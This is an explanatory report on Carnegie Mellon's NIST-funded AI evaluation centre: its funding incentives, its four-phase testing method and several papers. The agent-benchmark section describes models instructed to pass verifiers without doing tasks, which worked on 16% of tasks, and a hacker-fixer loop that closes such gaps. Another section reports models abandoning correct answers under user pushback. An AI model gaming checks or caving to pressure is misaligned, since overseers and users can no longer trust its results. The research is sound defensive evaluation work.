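The grant also gives CMU a financial interest in its relationship with NIST, which alone decides whether to extend an award or add money to it. The decision depends on the recipient's performance, the available funds, and whether the work is still relevant to the programme's "mission and priorities". NIST usually funds only the first year of a longer project, but it committed AIMSEC's full $6 million at the start. NIST therefore probably had less influence during the two-year award than at its end, when the centre might want a renewal.

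Relevance to NIST's priorities may be the hardest condition to meet, because those priorities have changed. One of AIMSEC's three research streams covers accountability, transparency, fairness and explainability, which NIST counted among its priorities in 2024. In its 2025 AI Action Plan, the White House recommended that NIST remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from the AI RMF. NIST listed a revised framework among its upcoming work in March 2026, and later dropped fairness from the expertise it wanted in the consortium. A researcher who hopes for another grant now has a reason to propose work on security instead. This could happen without NIST censoring anything, and outsiders would not see which proposals researchers had decided against writing.

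Open publication protects against a different danger, that researchers bend their results to please a funder. Many of the papers on AIMSEC's *Publications* page are free to read, so other researchers can check the methods. AIMSEC also instructs authors to disclose NIST's funding and cite the award number, so readers can take the funding into account. The 2025 list includes a paper on giving the public a say in how governments use algorithms, so at least some affiliated faculty kept working on such subjects after the administration changed. However, the page lists work by affiliated faculty in general, and NIST may not have funded all of it.

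Funding from outside NIST can help CMU researchers choose their questions more freely. The Block Center's seed grants let CMU faculty study the AI RMF without a NIST grant, and most of the several hundred CMU faculty who work on responsible AI presumably do not depend on AIMSEC. But other funders have interests too. The Defense Department, which pays for CaTE, is part of the same government as NIST, and a company that sponsors research on evaluation may prefer tests that its own models pass.

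CMU researchers have shown they will disagree with the government in front of NIST. At the 2024 red-teaming workshop, with Tabassi present, Heidari argued that the definition in Biden's executive order left basic questions open. But that was seven months before NIST announced the grant, and she was criticizing the White House's definition, not a NIST method. A signed objection from AIMSEC's faculty to a NIST draft would be stronger evidence of independence. They had an obvious opportunity to submit one in early 2026, when NIST invited public comments on its draft guidelines for automated AI evaluations.

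## What the joint centre has produced on AI evaluation

AIMSEC, CMU's joint centre with NIST, has published a general method for evaluating AI systems, an open-source testing environment and lists of papers by its affiliated faculty. It also holds workshops and makes policy proposals. NIST may not have paid for all of this work, so each paper's funding needs to be checked separately.

### The four phases of an evaluation

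AIMSEC divides an evaluation into system scoping, model testing, red-teaming and field testing. To illustrate these phases, suppose a bank wants a language model to draft suspicious activity reports, which US banks must send to the Treasury when a customer's transactions may involve crime. A bank investigator will check each draft before filing it.

During system scoping, the bank decides what the model is for, what data it needs and where people will use it. It limits the model to writing up cases that an investigator has already opened, so the model will not choose which customers to report. The bank also decides which failures matter most, such as inventing a transaction or leaving one out.

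Model testing uses existing data to find out whether a model is worth testing further. The bank gives the model 500 old cases and compares its drafts with the reports that investigators filed. If one draft in ten contains an invented transaction, the bank can stop before anyone relies on the tool.

In red-teaming, technical experts and people who know the field try to break the system. A security specialist might check whether a criminal could influence a draft through the text attached to a payment. A former fraud investigator might try cases that look innocent until someone compares several accounts.

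Field testing uses pilots and trials to measure the effect on users and communities. If a few investigators use the tool for three months, the bank may learn that the drafts are accurate but the investigators have stopped checking them, which tests on old cases could not show.

AIMSEC also wants testing to begin earlier in development, which it calls moving "to the left", as on a timeline. Developers are under constant pressure to update their algorithms, training data and computing infrastructure, so test results soon go out of date. AIMSEC therefore proposes involving the people with a stake in the system from the start, so that engineers design it to be easy to test and collect evidence as they build it. The bank's engineers could, for instance, make the model link each sentence of a draft to the transactions behind it. Investigators could then trace an error quickly, and the bank could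 easily repeat its checks after every update. Adding those links later might mean rebuilding much of the tool.

This is sensible advice, though AIMSEC gives no figures for how much early testing saves. A company that builds its own system can follow the advice more easily than one that buys a finished model, because the seller has already made the main design decisions.

### Which papers NIST paid for

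AIMSEC's publication lists do not show which papers NIST funded, and they have changed over time. An earlier list had ten publications for 2025, all from May to July, while the current one has six for the whole year. The current list also has 14 for 2026, on subjects as varied as organ transplant guidance and how AI adapts stories to different cultures.

A paper's acknowledgements are a better guide to whether the grant funded it, because AIMSEC asks authors to cite award 60NANB24D231 if NIST funded their work. The grant almost certainly funded any paper that cites this number, though it may have covered only part of the work. A missing number is weaker evidence that the grant did not fund a paper, because authors may forget to include it or may thank NIST without citing the award.

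AIMSEC's earlier publication list includes the SEI's July 2025 technical report, *What Can Generative AI Red-Teaming Learn from Cyber Red-Teaming?* Cyber red-teaming is the older practice of attacking an organisation's computer systems, with its permission, to find weaknesses. The SEI has its own federal funding, so the listing is poor evidence that NIST paid for the report.

### From real uses to test scenarios

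One paper that does cite the award number, *Towards Apples to Apples for AI Evaluations* (2026), deals with the same kind of bank tool as the example above. Choong, Greene and colleagues wanted to make evaluations easier to compare, starting with the scenarios on which testers base them. Yee-Yin Choong and Kristen Greene work at NIST, and the other seven authors are from CMU.

The team designed a worksheet on which an organisation describes how it uses AI. It has six parts: the use case, the sector, the direct and indirect users, the intended outcomes, the expected benefits and harms, and the measures of success. After trying it with experts in healthcare, content moderation and intelligence analysis, the researchers used it to guide discussions with 17 experts from the US financial sector. These experts described six uses:

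- defending against cyberattacks
- helping software developers
- bringing together information on financial crime
- filing suspicious activity reports
- writing credit memos
- supporting call-centre staff

The researchers then had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4, expand the six uses into 107 scenarios. It first wrote titles and one-sentence descriptions, then added users, outcomes, benefits, risks and measures, using NIST's Generative AI Profile as the reference for risks. Finally, it wrote a short story about each use and an objective for a red team. People reviewed the output and adjusted the prompts after every step, and two team members checked all the scenarios.

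A scenario for the invented bank would name the investigator as the direct user and the customer as an indirect one. Two banks that used it would at least be testing the same task. The study shows that the process can produce scenarios, but the team has not yet used them to evaluate an AI system, so it has not shown that they make results more comparable. Choong and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how similar two scenarios must be for a fair comparison.

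They also wrote a rubric for deciding whether a scenario is ready to use, but have not formally tested it with experts. Two of its questions for judging a red-teaming objective repeat those for judging the use case, apparently by mistake. The range of uses is also narrow, because the experts came from large organisations and discussed only internal tools. This leaves out customer-facing chatbots, which the experts regarded as riskier.

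Even with better scenarios, banks would still find it hard to link a suspicious activity report to what law enforcement later does with it. A field test could therefore show that the tool saves investigators time without showing that it helps catch criminals.

### Stopping agents from cheating on tests

A realistic scenario is of little use if an AI agent can pass the test without doing the task. Many agent benchmarks rely on a verifier, a program that checks the result automatically. If the verifier is too loose, the agent may get full marks by faking the output it checks for.

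*Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (Zhong, Segal and colleagues, 2026) tests 1,968 tasks from five benchmarks for this weakness. The researchers gave three leading models a description of each task and told them to pass the verifier without solving it. The models succeeded on 323 tasks, or 16%. A language model decided which passes were cheats, and the researchers found no false positives when they checked the first 49 affected tasks by hand. The 16% figure measures how many tests are open to cheating, not how often agents cheat without being asked. One benchmark accounted for 238 of the 323 tasks.

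The researchers' remedy uses three AI agents in a loop:

1. A "hacker" gets up to three attempts to pass the verifier without doing the task.
2. A "fixer" changes the verifier to block the trick that worked.
3. A "solver" attempts the task honestly. If it passes, the change stays. If it fails, the program discards the change and gives the fixer a record of the failure.

The loop ends when the hacker finds no more tricks or the rounds run out. The hacker may read the verifier's code, which helps it find flaws that a stronger attacker might discover later. Fixers working on different tasks share their repairs.

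Zhong and colleagues ran the loop with Gemini 3 Flash and then attacked the repaired verifiers with a stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. The benchmarks were KernelBench, where models write fast code for graphics chips, and Terminal Bench, where agents work through a computer's command line.

| Share that passed the verifier | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| KernelBench, attacks using published tricks | 62% | 0% |
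| KernelBench, attacks without hints | 76% | 0% |
| KernelBench, honest attempts | 98% | 0%, then 98% after a further repair |
| Terminal Bench, attacks using published tricks | 50% | 39% |
| Terminal Bench, attacks without hints | 39% | 17% |
| Terminal Bench, honest attempts | 76% | 65% |

On KernelBench, the loop's final verifier initially rejected every honest solution as well as the attacks. The loop missed this problem because, to save effort, the researchers had replaced the solver with a fixed reference solution. That solution did not use the standard way of submitting custom code, so it still passed after the fixer blocked that route. A further repair let honest solutions through again while still blocking the attacks. The figures come from the verifier for a single task, although all 100 tasks in that part of KernelBench use the same checking method.

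The Terminal Bench run covered 77 tasks and used a real solver, but the verifiers still became stricter on honest solutions. On one task, a new check rejected valid solutions because they used a slightly different statistical method. Zhong and colleagues conclude that the loop preserves solver performance, which is too generous because performance fell from 76% to 65%. A benchmark's managers would have to decide whether blocking more cheats is worth marking more good answers wrong.

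The loop also cannot block a trick that its hacker never finds, and some tasks cannot be fixed. In one, an agent must erase a file securely, but the test environment cannot distinguish secure erasure from ordinary deletion.

Zhong and colleagues thank six supporters, including NIST, AIMSEC, the UK's AI Security Institute and the trading firm Jane Street. They do not cite the award number, so the paper fails the strict test, though NIST money probably supported some of the work.

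### Whether a model keeps to a correct answer

Other research at CMU measures how models respond when a user challenges a correct answer. In *Firm or Fickle?*, Li, Miao and colleagues (2025) took multiple-choice questions on 44 subjects from three existing datasets. They concentrated on questions that a model first answered correctly, then sent it eight kinds of follow-up message, including a simple request to check, an insult, a claim of expertise and a friendly remark that treated a wrong answer as correct. They repeated the same message in one experiment and sent all eight in random order in another.

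Average accuracy does not distinguish a model that gives way at once from one that holds out for several rounds. The researchers therefore designed a score that gives more weight to early answers:

score = s₀ + γs₁ + γ²s₂ + γ³s₃ + …

Each *s* is 1 if the answer in that position is correct and 0 if it is wrong, starting with the model's initial answer, s₀. The discount factor γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and ½ that makes each answer count for less than the one before. With γ set at 0.4 for illustration, a conversation with three follow-ups could produce these scores:

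| Initial answer and three follow-ups | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| right, right, right, right | 1 + 0.4 + 0.16 + 0.064 | 1.624 |
| right, right, wrong, wrong | 1 + 0.4 | 1.400 |
| right, wrong, right, right | 1 + 0.16 + 0.064 | 1.224 |
| right, wrong, wrong, right | 1 + 0.064 | 1.064 |

Because γ is below ½, one correct answer always outweighs all the later ones together. A quicker recovery earns a higher score, as the last two rows show. But a model that gives way on the second challenge and stays wrong also scores higher than one that slips once earlier and corrects itself. That ranking suits a user who acts on the first reply. For a patient who questions a chatbot at length and follows its final advice, the model that recovered would be safer.

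Li and colleagues tested six models from 2024 and early 2025, all now well behind the best. A model's initial accuracy was a poor guide to how accurate and consistent it would remain when a user persisted. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest initial accuracy, 85%, but averaged 63% over the follow-ups. GPT-4o began at 78%, averaged 71% and had the highest consistency score, 1.69. Gemini 1.5 Flash had the lowest consistency score, 1.25. Accuracy stayed fairly stable when the researchers repeated one message and changed more when they varied the messages.

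The team also tried a remedy on GPT-4o. They estimated the model's confidence in each answer from the probabilities it gave to its words, and added that estimate to the conversation so the model could use it. Average accuracy over the follow-ups rose from 71% to 75%.

Ramayya Krishnan, AIMSEC's research director, is one of the paper's five authors, and AIMSEC included the paper on its earlier list. But the only support it acknowledges is a fellowship from CMU's Center for Machine Learning and Health, so by the award-number test it is work by affiliated faculty, not a product of the NIST grant.

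### MARS, a shared place to run tests

On September 28, 2026, AIMSEC introduced MARS, the Model-Agnostic Rigorous Sandbox, an open-source environment for testing and evaluating AI systems. AIMSEC also calls it a measurement harness. A harness is the software that surrounds a model during a test and typically gives it a task, lets it use certain tools, records what it does and passes the result to a scoring program. A sandbox is a closed-off computing environment where an agent's mistakes should not affect anything outside. "Model-agnostic" means the harness does not depend on one developer's model.

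A common harness removes one source of unfair comparison. If the invented bank tested two models with different tools or time limits, it could not tell how much of the difference in their scores came from the models. With a single harness, it could give both models the same case files under the same conditions. Open code also lets outsiders inspect the set-up and repeat the test. But a harness does not fix a badly chosen task or a loose verifier, so the problems that Choong and Zhong studied would remain.

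### A national network for cyber testing

Krishnan, Eric Heim and Vyas Sekar published a policy memo on October 7, 2026 that proposed a "national federated agentic cyber range". A cyber range is a closed network where people can safely practise attacks and defences, and "agentic" refers to AI agents. The range would link separate, accredited testing sites under shared rules. The sites would evaluate software and help organisations that cannot afford testing.

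They would also pass verified findings to existing bodies that handle software flaws, for example through VINCE, a platform where the CERT Coordination Center brings together people who report flaws and the companies that must fix them. Verification matters because a false report can waste hours of a small software team's time. Shared rules should also make results from different sites easier to compare. However, the network would gather details of many unfixed flaws, which would make it an attractive target for attackers.

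CMU has an interest in the proposal because the CERT Coordination Center is part of its SEI. That is no reason to reject the idea, but a government that takes it up should also seek advice from outside CMU.

### Workshops on evaluating agents

AIMSEC held webinars in autumn 2025 on the science of AI evaluation and its use in finance and healthcare, and a seminar on AI agents in May 2026. Its largest known event was the workshop with Microsoft Research on October 22 and 23, 2026. AIMSEC expected 120 participants, including company and government staff, and wanted them to agree on common standards and measurement methods for testing and overseeing agents.

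CMU had already held a smaller workshop on the subject in October 2025, with the University of California, Berkeley, and the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank. More than 40 experts took part, some from government, according to Brookings' *How can we best evaluate agentic AI?* The workshop was the first in a series due to continue in 2026. Brookings' *Agentic AI evaluation* lists the aims as agreeing on the basic questions, setting a research agenda and building a network of experts to pursue it. These are early steps towards a standard, and government attendance does not show that anyone came from NIST.

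### NIST's part in the work

NIST researchers have worked with AIMSEC on at least one project. The scenario paper has two NIST authors, Theodore Jensen and Ryan Steed of NIST reviewed the manuscript, and the research ethics boards of both institutions approved the study. AIMSEC lists such collaboration among its aims, although a grant does not require it.

Joint authorship does not make a paper NIST guidance. NIST would have adopted the method if it recommended the worksheet to others or used the scenarios in its own evaluations. It could do so in ARIA, the NIST programme for which a consortium task group is to develop a tool kit. Choong and colleagues note that ARIA's pilot evaluation combined model testing, red-teaming and field testing. Those are also three of AIMSEC's four phases, but CMU could just as well have borrowed them from NIST.

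AIMSEC credits its faculty with contributing to NIST's red-teaming guidelines in its list of news and events. The entry concerns the February 2024 workshop, which predates the centre and had little visible effect on NIST's published guidance. No later entry, up to October 2026, mentions NIST adopting a result from the centre.
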